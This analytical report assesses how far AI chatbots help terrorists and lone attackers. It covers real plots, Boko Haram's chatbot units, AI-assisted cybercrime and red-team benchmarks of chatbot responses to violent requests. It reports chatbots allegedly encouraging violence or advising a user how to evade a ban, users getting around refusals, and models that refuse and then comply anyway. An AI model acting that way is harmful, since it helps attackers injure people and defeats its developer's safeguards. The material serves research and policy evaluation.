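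Past plots provide little evidence about how hard the later obstacles are. Only 23 of the 89 biological plots led to any use of a weapon, so few plotters found out how hard it is to cause mass casualties with one. If AI helps more people get as far as using a weapon, some will fail for reasons that hardly appear in the case files, and nobody can estimate from the existing cases how many would succeed.

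## What chatbots contributed to real plots

People planning real attacks choose what to ask a chatbot, unlike volunteers in uplift trials, who work on tasks that researchers set. Real cases can therefore show what kind of help attackers want and whether it was useful to them. Several organisations now collect such cases, but they use different criteria for including them.

### What the collections count

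*“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, covers only plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played a part in the preparation, and leaves out propaganda. It reports at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025 but analyses twelve. Both figures can be right, since eleven is a minimum and the twelfth plot may be older or may have come to light late. Eleven is the safer figure for the period since January 2025.

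Their opening example shows how little information about a case can be public. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but two months later the details were still secret.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, has a larger collection. By July 2026 its tracker held more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). A case counts if AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The tracker therefore includes killers with no ideology, and the organisation studies groups as well as individuals. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the organisation's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before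 the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding does not show that ChatGPT's answers improved the bomb.

Tech Against Terrorism links the cases in its tracker to more than 70 deaths. That total counts everyone who died in the attacks, whether or not a chatbot's answers helped the attacker, so it doesn't measure how many deaths AI contributed to.

The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a monitoring group in Washington, has the broadest inclusion rules. MEMRI says its study covers jihadist groups and their lone followers from 2022 to 2025, and includes propaganda such as posters and music videos. Its high-profile cases include the New Orleans truck attack, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The AI was a pair of smart glasses that the attacker had used to film the area on an earlier visit,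 which he could have done with an ordinary phone. Including a case like this makes a big difference to a death toll, since its 14 deaths would be a fifth of a total of 70.

In their December 2025 review, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber describe three ways plotters used AI: learning about a subject, making images of the planned attack, and refining tactics in conversation. They drew on their own database of plots and attacks in which someone used AI for operational planning. Only the first use is close to what uplift trials measure. Making an image of a planned attack teaches the user nothing, though it might strengthen his resolve.

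| Collection | Period | Whose cases | What counts as AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | Mainly since January 2025 | Terrorists and extremists in Europe and North America | Help with preparing an attack |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Up to July 2026 | Terrorists, violent extremists and other mass attackers | Acting as an "operational assistant" |
| Broekaert and Webber | 2025 | Terrorists and violent extremists | Help with operational planning |
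| MEMRI | 2022 to 2025 | Jihadist groups and their lone followers | Any notable use, including propaganda |

Broekaert and Webber found a notable rise in such cases during 2025. They also point out that people acting alone had long relied on forums, social media and messaging apps for the same kind of guidance, so some of the rise must come from plotters using chatbots in place of those sources. If a plotter asks a chatbot something he would otherwise have asked on a forum, the uplift is only the difference between the two answers.

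These totals mean little without a rough count of all plots. European Union countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual report of Europol, the EU's police agency. ICCT's twelve plots equal about a quarter of that number, but they are spread over two continents and a longer period, so the share of plots with known AI use is presumably much smaller. The actual share could be larger than the known one, since the police don't publish everything they find on a suspect's devices.

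### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a serving American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck exploded. Seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Investigators had his ChatGPT logs, which makes this one of the better-documented cases.

Las Vegas police said he had asked the chatbot about explosives, ammunition and whether certain purchases were legal. The sheriff said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal acts. The two statements are compatible, and neither depends on a lawsuit.

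ChatGPT probably made little difference to the outcome. The soldier had years of military training, and a search engine could have answered much of what he asked. A federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that experience. ChatGPT may have saved the soldier time or reassured him, but nobody has shown that he would have failed without it.

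ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the explosion as evidence that people have already used chatbots to facilitate "mass casualty events". That description overstates the attack, in which only the attacker died. The case does show that a person who knows a lot about weapons may still ask a chatbot simple questions, so finding such questions in someone's history is poor evidence that he needed the answers.

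### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

Months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, OpenAI staff flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for use linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police, according to *Killer Apps*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tests chatbots.

OpenAI faces several lawsuits over its and ChatGPT's role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. An investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones* reportedly found that ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). If that is right, the chatbot helped the attacker get around OpenAI's own response to the first warning signs. Testing only whether a model explains weapons would not detect this kind of help.

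The flagging and the ban are the best-supported parts of this account. The evidence for the tips comes from a journalistic investigation, and the claim that OpenAI or its chatbot is responsible for the deaths is still an allegation.

Technical advice probably mattered little here as well, since shooting people at close range takes no expertise. The conversations may have made the attacker more determined, but that is much harder to establish from a log. If OpenAI had alerted the police, they might have prevented the shooting, or they might have spoken to the attacker and found no grounds to act. A threat model based on what a chatbot can teach leaves out OpenAI's decision not to alert them, although that decision may have affected the outcome more than any answer ChatGPT gave.

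### Help with motive

In some cases the user seems to have got no technical help from the chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth. Police arrested him there, and he later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act. He had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Prosecutors read out messages in which the chatbot responded approvingly when he called himself an assassin, but the messages can't show whether he would have gone to the castle without them.

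A lawsuit before a federal court in California makes a more extreme claim. Dexter Ingram's *The handler was the app* describes the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who drove to a storage facility near Miami airport in September 2025, armed and in tactical gear. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini had convinced him it was conscious and captive, and had sent him to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, and that it is designed not to encourage violence.

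Ingram, who used to run the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, asks readers to treat the account as an allegation. If a court finds it accurate, the chatbot will have created an attempt where there was no plan before, an effect that uplift trials don't test for. Ingram thinks that in the overwhelming majority of cases people still radicalise through other people.

### Boko Haram's AI units

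The richest evidence on AI and terrorism concerns a group, Boko Haram, rather than a lone attacker. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, published a study of the group on 10 July 2026, based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. The interviewees came from both factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State's network.

The interviewees said both factions had set up specialist units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. These units had between five and 20 members, ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command. Few outsiders had expected such organised use. Less than a year earlier, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025)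 had tried to explain why terrorists were adopting AI relatively slowly.

Foreign jihadists supplied laptops and trained selected commanders, and at one session they taught around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. In an interview reported in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich stressed that AI adoption was organised and went well beyond a few commanders discovering it on their own.

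The units used several companies' chatbots before, during and after attacks. They asked for help with explosives, captured weapons and tactics. After attacks, they asked what had gone wrong. One former member said that AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another recalled that the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an attack, and had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. The chatbots refused some requests, but members with training could often get around the refusals.

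The faction linked to Islamic State kept failing to cross the defensive trenches around military bases, so it asked a chatbot how to do so on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died while practising and eight succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). In this episode, however, the group still needed trial and error. The chatbot gave it a method to try, and it had enough fighters to keep practising after most of those who tried it had died, which a lone attacker could not have done.

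A lone attacker can't absorb such losses. Asking a chatbot what went wrong last time helps only someone who will attack again, and a lone attacker has no trainer to help him when a chatbot refuses. Some of the most valuable uses Juelich describes therefore offer him little. He could still get help with planning and fixing faults, and he may need it more than a group does because he has no colleagues to ask.

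#### When the interviews took place

News reports give different dates for the interviews, which matters because chatbots have changed so much in the past few years. The Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) and The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* place them in the year before publication. But France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the latest to mid-2025, and Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024.

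The first three reports roughly agree, and their reporters had all spoken to Juelich. The other two probably confused the dates of the interviews with the dates of the events the interviewees described. Chow dates Boko Haram's most recent use of AI to mid-2025, and the foreign training ran from 2023 to 2025. Most likely, Juelich held the interviews in 2025 and 2026, and they mostly concern 2024. According to ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, some interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, so anything they said about 2025 may be second-hand.

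The study therefore describes chatbots that are roughly two years old. Today's models could give better help to anyone they answer, but they may also refuse more often. AI companies told The New York Times that their safety measures had become stronger. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work.

#### How far to trust the accounts

Ingram points out that the study rests on the interviewees' testimony, with no company logs and no forensic evidence that the fighters became more lethal. But Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and members of rival factions gave similar accounts. It is also plausible that chatbots answered such questions, since Tech Against Terrorism found in its own tests that about a third of responses gave usable help.

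Google disputes how useful the answers were. A spokesman told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in that conclusion and can speak only for its own chatbot. But the objection has merit, because a fighter may remember that AI solved a problem when it gave him only a general idea and his mechanics worked out the details.

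The bigger difficulty is that commanders got AI along with other help. The foreign jihadists who taught them to use chatbots presumably also knew a lot about fighting. If bombs became more powerful after the jihadists' visits, the cause might be their expertise, the commanders' practice or the chatbots. A commander who has just lost 60 of 200 fighters might also decide to send fewer next time without any advice.

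According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A passage quoted by ASIS International seems to go further, describing several improvements that together "enabled complex operations" which no single one would have allowed. Even if that is true, the interviews can't separate AI's contribution to that combined effect from the rest.

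### Was there a real operational gain?

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's study appeared, terrorism researchers who think the danger is overstated saw limited evidence that generative AI significantly improved what terrorists can do. They accepted that it made some work faster and easier, but they found few signs of new capabilities and judged that terrorists' use of it for propaganda and recruitment had little impact.

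Her findings are strong evidence against any assumption that terrorists use AI mostly for propaganda. At least one large group had made AI part of its military work by 2024, and because Islamic State's network supplied the training, other affiliates may well have received it too. The judgement about new capabilities holds up better, because Boko Haram already made bombs, attacked bases and repaired weapons, and former members described doing these things better.

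But an efficiency gain can still lead to more deaths. If a chatbot helps an attacker make the same kind of bomb twice as powerful, the attacker has gained no new capability in the sceptics' sense, but expected harm rises because each successful attack does more damage. The size of the gain matters more than whether it counts as a new capability, and neither the sceptics nor Juelich has measured it. The modest help that CSIS predicts would fit both sets of evidence.

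The sceptics' judgement is still fairly accurate for lone attackers. The Las Vegas soldier already had relevant training, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker used a method that required none. Chail received encouragement from a chatbot, and the claim about Gavalas also concerns his beliefs rather than his skills. The public record doesn't show that a chatbot made any of them capable of an attack they couldn't otherwise have carried out.

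The Boko Haram study gives some support to both sides of the argument over threat models. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the focus on chemical and biological weapons overlooks how extremists really use AI, and she wants governments and companies to concentrate on an "operational middle ground" of everyday problems. Yet some of her interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. Neither faction has acquired CBRN weapons, according to ADF Magazine. A group that already has trained operators and paid accounts would be well placed to try to acquire them if models became good enough, and a developer could reasonably cite that as a reason to keep testing for this risk.

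### What the case files leave out

All the collections contain only discovered cases. Police are more likely to catch careless plotters, and someone who describes his plans to a company's chatbot is careless. This could make AI-assisted plots look less competent than they are. A more careful person might run a downloaded model on his own computer and wipe it afterwards, and would then appear in the statistics as an attacker who used no AI.

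A different bias makes AI look more important. Chat logs survive on a phone or a company's servers, with dates and exact wording, while a conversation with a friend leaves no transcript. Investigators who find a log will report it, and journalists will put it in the headline. If the same attacker also learned from a video, a forum and a relative who hunts, the chatbot may get most of the attention because its contribution is the easiest to document.

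People publish the chat logs for their own reasons, and a few extracts from a long conversation can support opposing accounts. Lawyers suing a company will select the messages that look worst, and the company will emphasise the warnings its chatbot gave.

Trackers don't count attacks that a chatbot prevented. Someone may have given up after a chatbot refused to help, followed its bad advice and failed, or felt better after talking to it about his anger. He would have no reason to report it. A full account of AI's effect on violence would subtract these cases from the harmful ones, but nobody knows how many there are.

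The growing popularity of chatbots would also produce more cases even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Suppose that one plotter in ten used a chatbot in 2023 and five in ten did in 2025, because everyone was using them more. Out of 100 plots a year, the number involving chatbots would rise from 10 to 50, with no change in the number or severity of attacks. The rise that Broekaert and Webber found is evidence of use, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

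To know what a chatbot contributed, a researcher would need to know what the same person would have done without it, which nobody can observe in a single case. The closest substitute is a detailed sequence of events. A log would be fairly strong evidence if it showed that a plotter was stuck, that the chatbot correctly identified his mistake, and that he then changed his approach and succeeded. The evidence would be stronger still if he had already searched elsewhere and found nothing. Little of what police and litigants have made public about these cases is that detailed.

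Researchers could also compare many plots to see whether plotters who used AI got further, or took less time, than similar plotters who did not. They would have to account for the possibility that younger and more methodical people are more likely to use chatbots. ICCT's collection has eleven or twelve known plots, so chance alone could hide a sizeable effect or produce a false one.

Different organisations hold much of the missing evidence. Companies have the logs, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers like Juelich have interviews. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could pool this evidence. She thinks the Cambridge interviews are imperfect on their own but could become very valuable alongside other information. For example, investigators might be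 able to use the companies' logs to check whether the answers Boko Haram received were as useful as its former members remember.

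## Lone attackers and cyberattacks

Terrorism researchers know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, although governments have warned of one for years. In 2009 President Obama said that terror could come from a few keystrokes as well as from a suicide vest. But criminals break into computers constantly, because stolen data earns them money.

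That record concerns organisations and destruction. Taken alone, it makes developers' threat models look weaker on cyberattacks than on biological weapons, which plotters have at least used. But a lone attacker who wants to break into a computer faces different obstacles from one who wants to build a weapon, and most of them are easier to overcome.

### Why hacking is easier to practise

Attempting a cyberattack takes little effort and carries little risk, so a lone attacker can fail many times and keep trying. Someone who failed as often with homemade bombs would probably be dead or in prison. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using nearly the same approach each time. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them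 failed.

A hacker also finds out immediately whether an attempt worked. He can practise on his own computer, in private and often legally, until the attack works. People who build weapons in secret rarely get such feedback. Failure seldom injures a hacker, so he also needs less nerve.

One person can also pass a working program to another intact, whereas a bomb-maker's instructions don't convey his skill. But programs become less useful as defenders learn to recognise and block them, so one that everyone has may be of little use. A kitchen knife doesn't lose its effectiveness in this way.

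These advantages are greatest for someone who wants to steal data. An attacker who wants to damage a power station has to understand equipment he probably can't practise on, and a failed attempt may alert the operators. The more physical the intended harm, the more a cyberattack resembles the technical plots that usually fail.

### What ordinary cybercriminals do with AI

If AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, some sign of it should appear on the forums where beginners gather. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for such signs in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, whose title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents let one person run the equivalent of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots write code for people who can't, which brings in more beginners but leaves the business of cybercrime largely unchanged.

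The team searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

They found elements of both futures, but little evidence that AI had widely disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. AI mostly saved time for people who could already program, who used it instead of searching the web for error messages. Beginners got much less from it. They often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken, and a ready-made script was usually enough for them anyway. Many also valued learning from other people on the forum, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

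Some sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards, supposedly designed for crime. Forum members often discussed these products, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one widely reported product wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere. From late 2024, users of mainstream chatbots complained that workarounds for refusals rarely lasted more than a week. The researchers, who are generally critical of the AI industry, took this as good evidence that safeguards help.

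AI made the most difference in schemes that people had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Some of these schemes still brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Hughes and colleagues argue that cybercriminals seldom discover new kinds of software flaw, and that they innovate mainly in how they make money and adapt tools that companies and governments developed. Terrorists seem to innovate in much the same way.

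The team later added threads up to 10 July 2026. By then forum members had widely adopted Claude for everyday programming, as legitimate companies had. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished a project with AI but couldn't find a way to make money from it.

Anyone can join these forums, so the study misses invitation-only groups, and people with a profitable method have reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming hacking, someone would by now be selling tools or guides for it, as happened with earlier innovations. This inference is reasonable for criminals who want customers, but much less reliable for a lone attacker with a political motive, who has nothing to sell.

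### One person doing a team's work

AI companies see a different part of the population, because they can examine the accounts of people who misuse their models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, while *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) puts some of them above $500,000. Anthropic judged that the work would otherwise have required a team.

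Another criminal in the same report sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. The seller had only basic coding skills, and Anthropic concluded that they could not have built or repaired the main components without Claude. Buyers would have needed even less skill. This case is the clearest public example of AI supplying skill that a cybercriminal lacked. It conflicts with the general pattern on the forums, but one such seller could easily exist among thousands of beginners who made no progress.

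It can be hard to establish that an attacker was alone. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one or more hackers used AI to steal tax and voter records from Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single unknown user who was active for about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group that used both Claude and an OpenAI model over two and a half months. Both accounts come from the same security company, Gambit Security. The case is good evidence that a few people can do great damage with AI, but it shouldn't count as the work of a lone actor until someone establishes that there was only one attacker.

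In the most relevant case, a French-speaking hacker with a political motive used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, and took party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then combined these with data from older breaches and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

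Anthropic found that one person had built the entire service. The hacktivist had also used a previously undocumented software flaw, with Claude's help, to get into at least four websites, which counts as malevolent innovation. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, which is consistent with this finding if the flaw was new but of a familiar kind.

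Nobody died, and Anthropic reports no destroyed equipment. The harm could still become physical, because someone looking for a person to attack could use a list of political opponents with their personal details. A developer that sorts harms into cyber and conventional might not count that risk under either heading.

### How much the cases prove

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded states and individuals, and that intent now distinguishes attackers more than sophistication does. But the company chose its most notable cases, which it says aren't typical. It also can't observe what the same people would have done without Claude. The hacktivist may already have been a good programmer, in which case AI saved months of work but didn't turn an amateur into an expert.

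OpenAI (2025), by contrast, found no evidence that its models had given new offensive capabilities to the hackers it had caught. It wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". In one case linked to Chinese intelligence requirements, it found that the operators mainly wanted small gains in work they already did, such as writing deceptive emails and fixing their tools.

The companies disagree less than their wording suggests. Anthropic also describes the attacks as familiar, and says the change is in how much work one person can do. That is still uplift, because someone who can attack 40 organisations in the time it used to take to attack two is more dangerous, even if every attack is of an old type.

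Anthropic's larger dataset partly addresses the problem of hand-picked cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on who the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much actual or potential harm was involved. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also measures how worrying an account is rather than whether its attacks succeeded.

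Most users wanted help preparing for an attack, and 69 percent used Claude to develop tools. Only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network after breaking in. That group had higher risk scores than the rest, and work at that stage usually requires more judgement. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skill tried to use AI in live operations.

Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation. This is weaker support than it seems for Anthropic's view that skill no longer matters much, because an account entered the dataset only if its owner had done enough to get banned and to leave a detailed trail. Beginners who asked a few confused questions and gave up are missing. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball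 players because short people rarely become professionals. Hughes and colleagues studied a population that includes many such beginners, and skill still made a large difference there.

### What the newest models add

All the hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used models weaker than the company's best. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, which it credits to their safeguards. The cases therefore understate what one person could do with the most capable models if the safeguards failed.

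An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked this claim against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

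The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

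Epoch AI found that Mythos raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That could help a lone attacker more than a team, because he has nobody to share the checking with. The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, which used to require a specialist.

Success against a test network doesn't guarantee success against a real one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Since those results from the spring, OpenAI has placed its Astra model at the highest cyber level in its own framework.

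### Motive or skill

Criminals rarely lack motive, and AI can give them more by making more attacks profitable. Suppose an attack takes $1,000 worth of work, and one victim in a hundred pays $50,000. The average return is $500, so the criminal loses money and stops. If AI cuts the cost to $100, he makes an average of $400 per attempt and has a reason to attack everyone he can. Anthropic expects lower costs to make it worthwhile to attack targets that criminals used to ignore. A shortage of skilled labour has limited criminals, and AI seems to be easing it for those who are already fairly competent.

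The same calculation doesn't apply to a lone attacker with an ideological motive. He usually wants to frighten or kill people, and stealing a database rarely does either. Criminals have sold hacking services for years, so an extremist with little skill but some money could have bought a modest cyberattack long before chatbots existed, but few seem to have wanted one. Wells found in 2025 that terrorists were taking up AI more slowly than organised criminals, although many of the tools were free and easy to use. He suggests that terrorists' existing methods may already serve their purposes well enough.

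Lack of motive therefore seems to limit ideological attackers more than lack of skill does, at least for the kinds of cyberattack that anyone could already buy. This may not hold for attacks that cause widespread physical destruction, because forums don't sell the means to carry them out. People who wanted to try but lacked the skill would have left no record, just like those who gave up on biological weapons. The absence of such attacks could therefore reflect a lack of skill as much as a lack of interest, and we could find out which if better AI models provide the missing skill.

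The threat models have one kind of evidence for cyberattacks that they lack for biological attacks. Real incidents, and not only trials with volunteers, suggest that AI lets one person do far more than before. But none of the lone attackers caused damage near the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's framework treats as severe, and most were after money. Developers can justify their cyber tests more easily by pointing to criminals and states than to lone terrorists. The main reason to keep lone ideological attackers in the models is the hacktivist, who already had a cause and used AI to pursue it against dozens of targets.

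## What tests of conventional violence have found

Under their frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to delay a model because it helped people plan stabbings or shootings. In 2026, three outside organisations published tests of how chatbots handle conventional attacks. All three got answers that could help an attacker, but only one compared those answers with what a web search would have found.

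### Whether chatbots will help

For *Killer Apps*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN collected 720 responses from ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as users interested in violence, in scenarios that included school shootings, knife attacks and political assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, a chatbot counted as discouraging violence only if it recognised the user's intent and warned about safety, morality or the law.

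Individual chatbots differed widely from these averages. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent. Claude discouraged violence 76 percent of the time, so if the researchers tested every chatbot equally often, the other nine did so only about 5 percent of the time on average.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. They are also weak evidence of uplift, because an answer can be actionable without being new. ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence. That was a poor response, but many schools publish such maps, so an attacker would hardly have needed ChatGPT to find one.

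A chatbot's poor judgement may still matter if its tone affects what someone does next. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A test of technical uplift would not measure this sign-off because it contains no information. *Killer Apps* does count how often chatbots tried to talk users out of violence, although nobody knows how often such warnings work.

Several companies disputed the findings. Meta argued that simulated conversations don't reflect how real people behave, and OpenAI called the method adversarial, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Meta's objection is partly fair, since the percentages can't show how often real users get such answers. OpenAI's is less convincing, because the testers signalled an interest in violence, which should have made the chatbots more cautious. Google and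 Character.AI said they had since tightened their safeguards.

### Whether the help beats a web search

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift directly. On 1 July 2026 it published the first run of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tested 27 models with single questions in English and graded almost 2,500 responses. The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases. About a third of all responses gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift", or help beyond what a web search would easily find. Whether the models answered also varied with the purpose a user gave for the request.

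In Hadley (2026), *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's director describes how the team judged this. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found "in a comparable period". Graders then compared the model's answer with that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer would not help anyone.

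This is a much better test than counting harmful-looking answers, but the result depends on how good the search was, and Hadley doesn't say how long the agent searched. Someone planning an attack for weeks has time for a long search, so an answer that beats a short one might save him a few hours without telling him anything he couldn't have found. OpenAI uses a tougher comparison for biological and chemical weapons, a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Some answers that count as uplift in the benchmark would probably not count under OpenAI's definition.

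Hadley also doesn't say who the graders were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which text came from a model. This is a serious gap because a grader who expects chatbots to be dangerous may give a fluent answer more credit than the same facts spread across five websites. Tech Against Terrorism has some stake in the result, since it offers to help developers add its list of misuses to their own tests.

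Terrorism researchers outside the project have similar doubts about uplift. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, asks whether a chatbot's information makes a qualitative difference if people can get it elsewhere. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall, and doubts that AI will make them more successful.

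Hadley concedes that a determined person will find most of the information, but argues that chatbots make this faster and easier, and that "a bomb-making coach" is different from a manual. This argument is plausible, but his benchmark can't test it, because a coach responds to what a student has tried and the benchmark stops after one answer.

#### What the average covers

The figure of one third is an average over models, so a little-used model counts as much as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Twenty-three of the 27 models were downloadable, and some were small. The figure therefore doesn't give the chance that a typical user would get dangerous help. DW's introduction to the story wrongly suggests that it means a third of chatbots will help and the rest won't.

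Two of the 27 models had had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Including them makes sense, since anyone can download them, but it raises the average. DW reports that 32 percent of all answers were usable. The main finding doesn't depend on these two models, because if the team asked every model the same number of questions, and every answer from those two was usable, the other 25 would still average about 27 percent.

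The ranking of individual models is less reliable. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, but each model gave only about 90 responses. At that sample size, a score of 33 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, or more if models tend to answer similar questions the same way. Claude's result is more believable because it also did well in *Killer Apps*, which used different testers and questions.

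### What a refusal rate leaves out

Tech Against Terrorism warns that a refusal rate "is not a safety rating". In its own data, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway in 15 percent of responses. Judging responses only by their opening lines would have put the refusal rate at 72 percent instead of 57.

Answering a question doesn't always help the person who asked it either. If 43 percent of responses were not full refusals and 32 percent were usable, about a quarter of that 43 percent added little to a web search. The refusal rate alone therefore makes the models look worse than they were in these cases. It can also make a model look better by hiding how serious its help was. Two models that each refuse 95 of 100 requests have the same refusal rate, even if one answers the other five with facts from an encyclopedia and the second answers them with a workable plan.

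Every question in the benchmark was meant to be harmful, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first. In ordinary use, that model would also refuse harmless questions from hunters, historians and crime novelists. A developer needs to know how often a model refuses harmless questions on the same subjects before deciding whether a higher refusal rate is an improvement.

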